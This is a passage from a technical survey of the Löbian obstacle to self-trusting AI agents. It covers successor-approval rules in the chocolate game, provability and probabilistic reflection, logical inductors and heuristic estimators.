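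Some later researchers expect that much of it does. One participant in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators* thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system, including that they carry over to successors, than to prove a safety condition for every action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a design for corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or shut them down. The design keeps the safety terms of the agent's utility separate from its performance reward, and the paper proves that the safety terms dominate even when the agent has learned them with some error. However, related theorems show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after an attacker has altered it. Over a finite horizon, the question becomes decidable and auditing becomes tractable.

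### The robot arm and the puppy

A puzzle from the same discussion is a good test of both positions. An AI controls a robot arm inside a box that contains cake ingredients, cooking tools, and a red button that kills a puppy. A planning module proposes actions, and a "puppy safety module" vetoes any plan that has a non-negligible chance of pressing the button or whose effects it can't predict, such as throwing tools at the walls. The puzzle assumes that the code has no bugs and the hardware works. The cakes are mediocre, so the designers let the planner edit a copy of the AI's code and install it, subject to the same veto. The planner might, for instance, propose replacing bubble sort with merge sort, a faster sorting routine. Is the puppy still safe, and can the AI still improve?

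One reader answered that the AI would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because the module's designers had not considered self-modification. That is right if the module has to prove that nobody will press the button after the swap. The new program will do whatever its own safety module allows, so the old module would have to prove that everything the new module allows is harmless. It can't prove this, so it vetoes merge sort.

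Suppose the designers weaken the requirement and let the module approve any edit that leaves the program at least as safe as before. A textbook proof shows that the two sorting routines return the same lists, and the edit doesn't change the safety module, so it approves the swap. Nobody has proved that the puppy is safe in absolute terms, but Athena took care of that, and the edit doesn't make the program any less safe.

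Fallenstein's worry returns when the changes are more ambitious. A safety module that better predicted where a thrown spoon lands could allow more recipes. To approve it, the old module would have to accept verdicts on plans that it can't evaluate itself. Or the planner might build a second arm, with its own controller, out of the cooking tools. No code in the AI changes, so the rule about edits doesn't apply, and the module must again predict what another reasoner will do. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about solutions in which an agent recognizes its own source code. In the discussion of *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, he wrote that all the ones he and Herreshoff had tried treated "modify self" differently from "do something in the environment". Such an agent could trust its rewritten self but not a copy it had built out of transistors.

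### Accepting a successor that is no worse

The easier standard in the puppy case was a comparison. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), cousin_it turned a comparison of this kind into a precise rule.

The setting is a small game in which a program X is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of a program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor those programs accept does too, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. X can consult an oracle for what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves, so computing time doesn't matter.

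Some winners are easy to write. X can take the chocolate and refuse all successors, or accept only programs with exactly its own source code. Refusing all successors is too restrictive, and requiring identical source code excludes programs that differ only in an irrelevant detail. X can also accept Y when PA proves that Y is a winner, but this is the proof-gated agent again, which refuses itself.

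If X instead accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", X accepts itself, since "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivially provable, but it also accepts everything else. Let S be the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", and suppose X accepts Y. By the definition of winning, X can then be a winner only if Y is one, so S holds. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if X accepts Y, then S. Since X accepts Y exactly when PA proves S, this amounts to a proof of □S → S, and by Löb's theorem PA proves S. X therefore accepts Y, even if Y always refuses chocolate.

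The rule that makes X a winner is based on how many steps it takes a program to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either.

1. X can't lose within one step, because its code says yes to chocolate.
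2. Let Y be any program that X accepts. PA has proved that Y is as safe as X for every n. If PA is sound, this is true, so Y can't lose within one step.
3. Since this holds for every successor X accepts, X can't lose within two steps.
4. By the same appeal to soundness, Y can't lose within two steps, so X can't lose within three, and so on for every number.

Counting steps closes the loophole because, if X accepts Y, X's safety for n + 1 steps guarantees Y's safety for only n steps. That is one step short of what the rule requires, so PA no longer automatically proves a sentence of the form □S → S. A program that refuses chocolate fails the test at n = 1, because PA proves that X is safe for one step and that this program is not.

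This X accepts itself, modified versions of itself that PA can prove are no worse, and every program that PA proves to be a winner. It can go on accepting such successors forever. Wei Dai suggested a variant in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts no successor that X would reject. According to cousin_it, at least one program passes the step-counting test but fails Dai's.

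Lines 2 and 4 assume that PA is sound. The reader has to make this assumption, because PA can't. X can't prove that it is a winner. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and X would accept programs that refuse chocolate, so a proof in PA that X never does so would also prove PA's consistency. X can prove that its successor is no worse than itself, but someone else has to judge how good X is.

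Fallenstein had tried a more elaborate countdown in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. In her game, a player's score doubles each time it safely accepts a new program, and an unsafe program will eventually make it self-destruct. Her agent reasons in PA together with trust in level K of the tower of ever stronger systems, where K is an unspecified number. It accepts a program if it can prove that the program is safe for K steps. Its trust in level K was meant to let it conclude that any program it accepts is safe for at least K − 1 steps. The agent itself would then be safe for K steps, which is what it has to prove in order to accept itself. Because K stays a symbol, the successor can run the same code, and the levels don't run out. A reader found a gap in the proof, and Fallenstein posted a second attempt. Here too, the argument that the agent is safe comes from someone outside it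 who trusts every finite level of the tower.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor returned to the chocolate game in May 2025, in *Working through a small tiling result*. He changes what it means for a bot to be good, rather than having bots compare themselves with their successors.

He begins with the natural definition, under which a bot X is good if X and every bot in every chain of accepted successors starting from X take the chocolate. In other words, X takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

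The original bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if □good(Y), where □ means provability in some system T. To accept itself, it would have to prove □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y, including bots that refuse chocolate. This is the Löbian obstacle, so the bot rejects itself. Payor replaces "good" with a property he calls goodnew, whose definition has one extra □.

1. goodnew(X) means that X takes the chocolate and that, for every Y that X accepts, □goodnew(Y).
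2. The new bot takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if □goodnew(Y).
3. To accept itself, it must prove, for every Y, that □goodnew(Y) → □goodnew(Y).

Line 3 is trivially true, so the new bot accepts itself. The original bot had to show that its successors would be good, but the new one only has to show that each will come with a proof.

The definition of goodnew in line 1 refers to goodnew only inside a box, so the technique that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem also produces goodnew. A commenter worried that such an equation might have many solutions, and that bots built on different solutions wouldn't trust each other. He withdrew the objection when he noticed that, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

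The new bot accepts the original bot and everything that the original would have accepted. It also accepts a successor whose proof checker is twice as fast. The faster bot finds more proofs, but whatever it accepts still has a proof, which is all line 1 requires. The original derivation did not allow this harmless upgrade.

Suppose the new bot accepts Y, Y accepts Z, and Z accepts W. The new bot has a proof that Y takes the chocolate. For any Z that Y might accept, it has proved that there is a proof that Z takes the chocolate. For W, it has proved that there is a proof that there is a proof. Each generation adds a box, so the claim about the millionth bot has nearly a million. Someone who believes that T is sound can remove the boxes one at a time and conclude that every bot in the chain takes the chocolate. Payor explicitly states that goodnew implies good if T is sound, but T can't prove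 its own soundness.

He says a commenter called Giles had the idea thirteen years earlier. A comment under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* does describe something very similar. It calls a program "quasi-safe" if the program doesn't self-destruct now, PA proves that it won't after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it won't after two steps, and so on. The commenter adds that showing quasi-safe programs are really safe requires a proof system stronger than PA.

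Payor gives an example of a reasonable successor that his bot still rejects. The successor accepts a program when it finds a proof *that a proof exists* that the program is good. A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* asked how this differs from finding a proof that the program is good. If T is sound, the difference doesn't matter. But inside T, "S is provable" means that some number codes a proof of S, and T can't in general get from a proof of that claim to a proof of S. To approve the successor, the bot would have to infer □goodnew(Y) from □□goodnew(Y), which is the same step from "S is provable" to S that Löb's theorem blocks, with □goodnew(Y) as S.

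Payor's bot also rejects a successor that reasons like itself but uses T plus the soundness schema for T. For the bot to accept it, T would have to prove that T certifies everything the stronger system certifies. For a bot that refuses chocolate, this means proving that if T is consistent, the stronger system is too. The stronger system already proves that T is consistent, so it could combine the two results to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The bot can hand over to a successor with more computing power, but not to one that adds even this modest axiom schema.

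Payor explains the obstacle in terms of proof length. The original bot needs one proof, of some fixed length, to show that all future proofs of any length can be trusted. For a particular limit, such as a million symbols, T can prove that if S has a proof within the limit, then S holds, because it can check every candidate. Löb's theorem applies when a single proof must cover every length. Payor calls his fix brittle and specific to the problem. It works because the successor was going to search for a proof anyway, which left a place to put the extra box. He would prefer a theory of self-knowledge that needed no such fix.

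### Belief in a logic from outside it

Morgan Rogers has argued that agents don't need a fix. Anyone who uses a logic L to draw conclusions about the world already believes that L's theorems are true when its symbols are read as intended. This belief can't be a theorem of L, because it is about the mapping from L's symbols to things in the world, and on Rogers's account the symbols can't refer to that mapping. The agent still holds the belief, since otherwise it would never act on its own proofs. The belief covers any valid proof in L, so if a subordinate with more computing power produces one, the agent has the same reason to accept the conclusion as if it had found the proof itself.

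A critic replied that this is in effect the earlier step from T to T+. The agent can trust others that use L, but not those that also share its belief about L, so it can't trust agents like itself. Rogers answered that the agent doesn't need to care what its subordinate believes about the logic. The subordinate might manipulate symbols without having any beliefs, or even work in an inconsistent extension of L, as long as it hands over only valid proofs in L.

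The critic then asked what Rogers's agent would do differently from the one in the 2013 paper. Rogers said it would do nothing differently, because its reasoning stays the same. The critic replied that the theorem about the 2013 agent therefore still applies, and no reinterpretation of Löb's theorem can change that. The critic also pointed out that the belief can be stated formally after all, since Tarski had shown how a stronger language can describe truth for a weaker one. Rogers saw some merit in a two-level logic but worried that it would lead to an infinite regress of stronger and stronger logics.

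Rogers is right about delegating theorem proving. An agent can check a finished proof from any source, and Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from acting on the result. The obstacle concerns proofs that don't exist yet and a successor that will have to approve successors of its own. Suppose agent A believes that L is sound, so it can trust any action its successor B takes based on proofs in L. Then B considers building C, which also uses L. B can't approve C without believing that L is sound. But if B acts on that belief, it is relying on more than proofs in L, and A's belief in L's soundness is no longer enough for A to trust what B does. So Rogers's distinction allows one more generation of successors, the same as adding one level to the tower.

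Payor's bot could serve as the design the critic was asking for, though Payor doesn't offer it as one. The bot takes the existence of a proof as enough reason to trust a successor, without ever stating that proofs are true. Its acceptance rule incorporates the belief that Rogers describes.

### Giving up introspection

Another option is to change the rules of belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, works in epistemic logic, where K(S) means "the agent knows S" and B(S) means "the agent believes S". He points out that Löb's theorem holds for any such operator, not just for provability, if the operator obeys the three standard rules of provability and the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Applied to belief, one of these rules is that the agent believes every theorem of the logic (necessitation), and another is that if it believes S, it believes that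 it believes S (positive introspection).

Standard logics of knowledge add the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Together with Löb's theorem, this makes the agent know every sentence, including false ones. Standard logics of belief add the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. By necessitation, the agent believes this about itself, so it ends up believing a contradiction, like a system that proves its own consistency.

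Ahrenbach keeps the principles that knowledge is true and belief is consistent, but gives up positive introspection. He also gives up negative introspection, the principle that an agent who doesn't know something knows that it doesn't, because it would bring positive introspection back. He replaces negative introspection with a weaker condition, that an agent believes S only if, as far as it can tell, it might *know* S. He rejects as overconfident a stronger version, on which the agent believes that it knows everything it believes. That version would also bring positive introspection back.

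In theory, this is a considerable gain. The agent believes its own beliefs are consistent, whereas no consistent proof system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency. The agent can also trust itself about a sentence without already believing it. The logic allows this trust but doesn't provide it, so a designer would still have to specify when the agent should trust itself.

The tradeoff is that the agent may believe S without believing that it believes S. This is plausible enough for people, but odd to require of a program that can look up its own conclusions. Dropping positive introspection also doesn't help a proof-gated agent, because for proofs, □S → □□S follows from the system's ability to check proofs, so it isn't an axiom that anyone could delete. Ahrenbach's logics instead describe agents that act on beliefs that don't behave like proofs.

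The knowledge half of these logics has a more serious problem. Let G be the sentence "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know G. That is G itself, so the logic has proved G. By necessitation the agent knows every theorem, so it also knows G, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It requires only necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true. Ahrenbach keeps both, and he insists that his agents can form sentences like G. Dropping introspection is therefore not enough to make the knowledge half consistent. This argument doesn't apply to the belief half alone, because beliefs don't have to be true.

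### Where the unproved assumption goes

The rules of cousin_it and Payor show that one part of the obstacle is an artifact. A proof-gated agent does not have to reject a copy of itself, and it can approve an endless line of successors without moving to a weaker system each time. The agent in the original derivation refused because its designers required it to prove that every successor's actions would be good. It no longer has to refuse if they require it to prove something slightly different.

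Someone must still assume that T is sound, but now the designers do so instead of the agent. This adds very little to what they must assume, since they already had to trust T when they switched on the first agent. The same assumption covers every later generation, however many there are. In these toy settings, then, a chain of proof-gated agents can be as trustworthy as its first member.

But the agent can't reconstruct the designers' reason. The chocolate programs accept successors because someone who trusted T wrote a rule into their code, not because they have worked out that this leads to more chocolate. Such a rule is enough in a game with two questions, but an agent that weighs all its actions by their consequences, and for which building a machine is one action among many, would have to work out for itself why a successor with the right proofs is worth building. Paul Christiano, who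 worked with MIRI on these problems, wrote in the debate with Steinhardt that no existing formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He agreed that nobody expects the Löbian obstacle itself to destroy the world, but he saw it as a precise example of something that any consistent account of reflective reasoning has to deal with.

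Whether the new rules work also depends on the kind of goal. A chain of agents meets the goal of always taking the chocolate as long as no member fails to take it. In the procrastination paradox, the goal is instead to press a button at some point. Following Payor's pattern, we can call a bot good if it presses the button now or hands over to a successor that is provably good. A bot that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then good if and only if it is provably good. By Löb's theorem, T proves that this bot is good, although nobody ever presses the button. T may still be sound, since the bot does fit the definition. To rule the bot out, the designers would have to add another condition, such as a deadline that comes one step closer with every handover.

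## Replacing certainty with probability

In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Wei Dai pointed out that a proof-gated agent has a problem even if nobody ever offers it a successor. Suppose the agent knows that it will one day be able to blow up the Earth, and that it will do so if it proves that this maximizes utility. If its formal system is inconsistent, it can prove anything, including this. The agent can't prove that its system is consistent, so it can't prove that it won't blow up the Earth, and so it can't prove that staying alive is better than shutting itself down at once. Wei Dai concluded that the problem came from deciding purely by proof and had little to do with self-modification.

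Paul Christiano gave a similar example when a commenter asked for a plausible case in which Löb's theorem would cause a machine to fail. Someone offers the agent $10 to kill itself. Refusing is better only if the agent will do more than $10 worth of good with the rest of its life, and to prove that, it would have to trust proofs it hasn't found yet. Whether it accepts depends on which option its designers made the fallback. If the fallback is to refuse, the agent probably survives, but only because it is unlikely to have a proof that dying for $10 is at least as good, and not because it expects to do any good.

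A person who turns down the $10 has no proof that the rest of their life will go well, but thinks it likely enough. The obvious repair is to let the agent act on probabilities too. Christiano agreed that real agents will probably not use logic in the naive way, but he thought this answer was incomplete. Probability, he wrote, "softens the impossibility proofs, but we still lack possibility proofs". It may no longer follow that an agent can't trust itself, but someone still has to describe an agent that does.

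Wei Dai suspected that AI builders would have to do this anyway, because an AI that can't predict that its later self will behave sensibly can't carry out even a simple plan. Fallenstein replied that evolution had solved this problem for humans without making them extremely reliable. An AI might likewise plan well enough to be powerful but not be reliable enough to keep its goals through a long series of rewrites.

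### Where Löb's proof stops

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong tested whether the proof of Löb's theorem still works when probabilities replace proofs. He considered a system with a symbol P for the probabilities it assigns to sentences, including sentences about P. He replaced "S is provable" with "P(S) is at least 1 − a", where a can be any number below 1. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then be that if the system proves "if P(S) is at least 1 − a, then S", it already proves S. If this held, an agent could not trust its own confident beliefs, just as a proof-gated agent cannot trust its own proofs.

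Löb's proof needs three rules about provability, and Armstrong gave each a probabilistic version.

1. If the system proves A, it also proves that P(A) is as close to 1 as you like.
2. If P(A) is at least 1 − a, then for any b greater than zero, the system is almost certain that P(A) is at least 1 − a − b.
3. If P(A implies B) is at least 1 − a and P(A) is at least 1 − b, then P(B) is at least 1 − a − b.

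The system must itself be able to prove the rules about self-knowledge and inference. The small margin b in the self-knowledge rule determines the outcome.

Suppose the system proves "if P(S) is at least 88%, then S". As in the original proof, there is a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 90%, then S". The system can now reason as follows.

1. Suppose P(L) is at least 91%.
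2. By the self-knowledge rule, with a margin of one percentage point, it is almost certain that P(L) is at least 90%.
3. L and "P(L) is at least 90%" together imply S. By the inference rule, P(S) is only slightly below 91%, and so above 88%.
4. By the hypothesis, S is true.

This proves "if P(L) is at least 91%, then S". To finish as Löb did, the system would need to prove "if P(L) is at least 90%, then S", which is L itself. The one-point gap comes from the margin in line 2. A smaller margin narrows the gap, but only a zero margin closes it. The system could then prove L, and from L prove S. Löb's original proof has no such gap because a sentence either has a proof or doesn't.

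Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the probabilistic Löb's theorem, which shows that the theorem is false and not just that one proof of it fails. Let F be any contradiction. The system proves not-F, so it proves that P(not-F) is nearly 1. If it also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that P(F) is nearly 0 and can refute "P(F) is at least 90%". A conditional whose first half is false is trivially true, so the system proves "if P(F) is at least 90%, then F". By the theorem, it would then have to prove F, which a consistent system can't do.

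This argument doesn't work in an ordinary proof system. The system also proves not-F, but it can't prove that F has no proof, since that would prove its own consistency. The rules of probability ensure that confidence in a sentence excludes confidence in its negation, but the system can't prove the corresponding rule for provability.

The margin is therefore compulsory. A system that knew that probabilities add up to 1 would prove F if its margin were zero. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) gets a matching result from a short list of axioms for probabilities that apply to sentences about those same probabilities. Adding the axiom "if P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1" makes the list inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is not 1". If its probability were 1, the system would be certain of that,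 and therefore certain that the sentence is false, which is impossible. So its probability is not 1. But then the sentence is true, and the system has just proved it, so its probability has to be 1 after all.

Armstrong's counterexample gives an agent no usable trust. The system "trusts itself" about F only because it knows it will never be confident of F. An agent considering a successor needs trust in cases it can't settle beforehand, such as whether a plan the successor has yet to invent will be safe. The counterexample also assumes that some system obeys the rules. When a reader asked Armstrong how he knew the system was consistent, he replied that nobody had that system yet.

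Part of the obstacle also survives for an agent that uses probabilities alongside proofs. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent system containing their axioms proves "whatever this system proves has probability 1". The system proves that a contradiction, F, has probability 0. If it also proved that everything provable has probability 1, it could conclude that F is not provable, and so would have proved its own consistency. The same argument works for "probability of at least 1%", so the agent can't even prove that it will always give its theorems a probability that high. It may still be very confident that they deserve far more, and unlike a proof-gated agent, it can act on that confidence.

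### Why self-knowledge needs a margin

A probabilistic agent trusts itself if its credence (degree of belief) in X is about p, given that it assigns X a probability of about p. Such an agent can use its own opinion as evidence. If it learns that, after careful thought, it is 95% confident that a successor is safe, it can conclude that the successor is about 95% likely to be safe.

The word "about" is essential, though some philosophers have thought it could be dropped. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's credence in X today, given that their credence in X tomorrow will be p, should be exactly p. A well-known objection involves a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tomorrow shouldn't become confident today. The objection depends on the passage of time, and van Fraassen considered the principle uncontroversial when no time passes.

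Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this supposedly uncontroversial version contradicts their axioms. Their proof uses the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 1". If its probability is 1, the sentence is false, so one's credence in it conditional on its probability being 1 should be 0. Exact self-trust requires that credence to be 1. The conflict disappears only if one gives the supposition probability 0. But then one is certain that the sentence is true, so its probability is 1, and one can work this out, which contradicts giving the supposition probability 0. They also report a proof by Campbell-Moore that replacing the exact value p with a range from a to b, endpoints included, doesn't help. Their own result even counts against van Fraassen's original principle, because sometimes no new evidence arrives overnight and tomorrow's credences are the same as today's.

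In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky uses the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" to show what goes wrong and how a margin helps. Someone who knows exactly what probabilities they assign has a reason to change any probability they give this statement. If they assign it less than 30%, it is true, and since they know this, they should be certain of it. If they assign it 30% or more, it is false, and they should give it a probability of zero.

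Someone with slightly imprecise knowledge of their own credences can assign 30% to the statement "My credence in this statement is below 30%." They think there is about a 30% chance that their credence is slightly below 30% and about a 70% chance that it is slightly above. They are certain that it is over 29.99% and under 30.001%, and are unsure only about which side of 30% it falls on.

### An assignment that no program can compute

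Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász turned this idea into a theorem at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. They spent most of the week proving that successive versions of Christiano's proposal could not work, and found a working version a day after the workshop was due to end. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that can't define truth for its own sentences can still contain a symbol for their probabilities.

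Their reflection principle requires that whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that the probability lies in that range. The margin comes from the word "strictly". If the 30% statement has a probability of exactly 30%, the principle makes the system certain that the probability is between 29.9% and 30.1%, but leaves open whether it is below 30%.

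The proof that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences meets this condition uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The 30% statement shows how this works. Imagine a graph with the system's current credence in the statement along the bottom and the credence it should have on reflection up the side. The graph is at 1 below 30% and at 0 above 30%. A credence is stable where the graph meets the diagonal, because the current and reflective values agree there. With exact self-knowledge, the graph jumps across the diagonal without meeting it. The reflection principle allows any value from 0 to 1 at 30%, which fills the jump with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a crossing for all sentences at once.

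Christiano considered the margin a minor drawback. A system can believe that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70%, but not that it is exactly 70%, and programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

This system is completely wrong about some sentences, not just slightly imprecise. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, Maurmann (2014) tried to prove a version of Löb's theorem for it and found where the proof fails. He used a sentence L equivalent to "if P(L) is greater than 0, then P(S) is 1". The reflection principle implies that this conditional holds for the system's actual probabilities, whatever S is, so one would expect the system to accept L. But if P(S) is less than 1, the conditional can hold only if P(L) is exactly 0, so the system assigns probability 0 to a true sentence about itself. Detecting this error would require distinguishing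 a probability of exactly 0 from a very small one, and this is what keeps Löb's argument from going through.

Imprecise self-knowledge can also lead to bad decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* imagined an agent that can take $5 or a bet that pays $10 unless a sentence G is true. G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 10%", so the agent gives it a probability of 10%, and the bet is worth $9. Yet the agent may take the $5 every time without being inconsistent. It knows it has practically no chance of betting, and the reflection principle puts no useful limit on its beliefs about what would happen if it did. It can therefore believe that if it bet, G would probably be true. That belief makes the bet look worth less than $5, so the agent never bets and never has reason to revise the belief. Another participant had run into similar difficulties when trying to build a decision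 theory on the paper's result.

Wei Dai had a different complaint, that the theorem didn't seem to be about the kind of trust an AI needs. He wanted a system that could expect a copy of itself that had thought for longer to have more accurate beliefs than its own current ones. That would give it a reason to keep thinking, or to build a more powerful version of itself. Christiano answered that P was meant to serve as the notion of truth, and that one needs such a notion before one can define accuracy for the copy's beliefs.

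This defense seems right, but it implies that probabilistic reflection and self-trust are different. An agent has probabilistic reflection if its beliefs about the probabilities it assigns are accurate within a margin. It can know that it is 90% sure of its successor and have no view on whether that confidence is a reason to trust the successor.

Christiano also reported a result about self-trust. He and his collaborators had an algorithm whose credence in X, given that this credence lies between a and b, also lies roughly between a and b. He called this Property R. The property avoids Campbell-Moore's contradiction by including the endpoints of the range in some places and excluding them in others. The algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. More importantly, they had no algorithm that both has Property R and is certain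 that it does. An agent deciding whether to build a copy of itself needs this certainty, because it has to believe that the copy's opinions are trustworthy. Payor's chocolate bots had a similar limitation, since their successors behaved well but the bots could not prove it.

Yudkowsky said that the theorem from the workshop had not resolved the Löbian obstacle. To consider it resolved, he wanted a version that a computer could calculate and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. No computer could calculate the probability assignment in the theorem. It assigns 1 to every sentence that the underlying system proves and 0 to every sentence that it refutes. A program that calculated these probabilities to within 10% could sort all sentences into two piles, those above 50% and the rest, with every theorem in the first and every refutable sentence in the second. No program can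 do this for a consistent system that handles arithmetic.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far out of reach such probabilities are. It starts from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of scientific inference, that its language be rich enough for science and that a reasoner be able to access its probabilities. If every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, then no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities, because "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The most natural weaker requirement is only that the probabilities respect what is provable. A formula can then define them, but no program can compute them.

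### Trusting one's later beliefs

A reasoner that runs on a computer therefore has to give some theorems a probability below 1, at least until it has found their proofs. *Logical Induction* (2016) is about such reasoners. A logical inductor is a program that assigns new probabilities to sentences every day while a slow theorem prover works through the proofs. One can think of the probabilities as prices at which traders buy and sell bets on the sentences. The program sets the prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If its mistakes followed a pattern that an efficient program could spot, a trader could exploit the pattern forever, so such patterns fade in the long run.

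One such pattern would be to undervalue its own later opinions. If the inductor knew that it was likely to become confident of a sentence and yet priced it low today, a trader could buy now and sell later. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors makes this precise:

E_n[ 1(φ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ] ≳ p · E_n[ Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ]

Here E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and P_f(n)(φ) is the probability it will assign to the sentence φ on a later day f(n). The term 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind(...) is roughly 1 if the bracketed condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right shows that today's credence in φ, given that the later credence will be above p, is at least about p. This is close to what Wei Dai asked for, and a computer can run the inductor, though slowly.

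"Roughly 1" and "about" each stand for a qualification. Ind climbs from 0 to 1 over a short interval instead of switching exactly at p. If p is 90% and the interval is two percentage points, a later credence of 91% counts as half meeting the condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the same theorem and calls the version with an exact cutoff "false and undesirable". The sentence "on day f(n), my credence in this sentence will be at most 90%" shows why. If the later credence is above 90%, the sentence is false, and a reasoner that still gave it 90% on that supposition would be making an obvious mistake. A reasoner therefore should not defer to its later self without limit.

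The other qualification matters more for the Löbian obstacle. The symbol ≳ means that the inequality holds in the limit. Any shortfall shrinks toward zero as the days pass, but the theorem gives no date by which it will be small. If an agent must decide on day 1,000 whether to hand control to a later version of itself, it could trust that version far too little on that day, or on every day for the first million years, without contradicting the theorem. This may be tolerable for an agent that makes many small decisions and can recover from the early ones, but the theorem offers no guarantee for a single irreversible decision.

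### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

An agent that trusts its later beliefs might still not trust how it will act on them. A tiling theorem has been proved for an agent built on a logical inductor, but only under strong restrictions. On each turn, the agent chooses action 0 or action 1, whichever it expects to lead to more utility, and its utility depends only on the whole sequence of actions. For any fixed number of turns, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing its next actions itself as by letting another program B choose them, so it has no reason to replace itself.

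The theorem covers only a program B whose choices the agent can work out in advance and write down as a list. B can't respond to what it observes, and its choices can't depend on what the inductor will believe later. The theorem leaves out any B too complex for the agent to simulate, which is the case the Vingean principle is about. The agent learns to prefer its own judgment to a fixed list of moves, which is much weaker than learning to trust a successor smarter than itself.

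An inductor also gets no feedback about actions it never takes. Its prediction of what would happen if it rewrote its code may be badly wrong and stay that way, like the belief that kept the agent in the earlier example from betting. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent would still judge its options correctly if B had chosen its last few actions, even though the agent may never have been in that position.

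The restriction to a fixed number of turns is also hard to remove. Each extra turn doubles the number of possible recent histories for which the agent's judgment has to be accurate. If the number of turns grew as the agent got older, new histories might appear faster than it could learn to handle the old ones. The exposition of the theorem compares this to a swimmer and a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer is sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but she isn't quite sure that she would choose to keep swimming at each point along the way. Over a long enough distance, these small doubts are enough to keep her on the shore.

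An agent with good reason to trust its later self can still go wrong if that self will have forgotten something. If the agent keeps a record of only its most recent actions, it will eventually forget that B was ever in charge. It may then misjudge its situation in a way it can foresee now, so deferring to that later judgment would be a mistake. Some of these problems come from how this proof works, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's 2025 theorems about expected-utility agents start from different assumptions. But the lack of feedback about untried actions would affect almost any agent that learns from experience.

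### Reasons that later arguments can overturn

Logical inductors assign probabilities by learning from the theorems they have seen. Mathematicians often judge whether a statement is true by giving a plausible argument that falls short of a proof instead. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether such reasoning can be made precise, and they suggest that a reasoner that uses it might be able to trust itself.

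One of their examples is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number chosen at random up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If one assumes that x and x + 2 are prime independently, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and infinitely many in all. Known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same argument also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until one notices that every such pair contains an even number. So the conclusion can be wrong even when each step was reasonable given what one had noticed. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a statement and a set of such arguments and gives a best guess, which further arguments may change.

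Suppose someone gives the estimator an argument that there *exists* a convincing argument that a quantity X is large. If the estimator trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X without waiting to see the second argument. In a proof system, the corresponding step would be from "S is provable" to S. According to Christiano and colleagues, Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule out this step for the estimator. The estimator treats the existence of an argument as a reason to believe the conclusion, but it doesn't have to assign a high probability to the conditional "if there is a convincing argument that X is large, then X is large".

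The difference matters because Löb's proof uses that conditional as a premise. Once a system has proved "if S is provable, then S", it can combine this with anything else it has proved, including facts about a deliberately troublesome sentence like L. A reason that other arguments can outweigh doesn't have to hold in every such combination. If the argument for X turns out to rest on a suspiciously self-referential sentence, the estimator can return to its earlier estimate.

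They sketch how an estimator that accepts ZFC might even become almost sure that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove if it is consistent. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many. For every finite set of its axioms, ZFC can prove that this set is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof always exists. An estimator that is persuaded by knowing that an argument exists would then be almost sure that each finite set is consistent. There are only countably many finite sets of axioms, so it could conclude that almost surely all of them are consistent, and therefore that ZFC is too.

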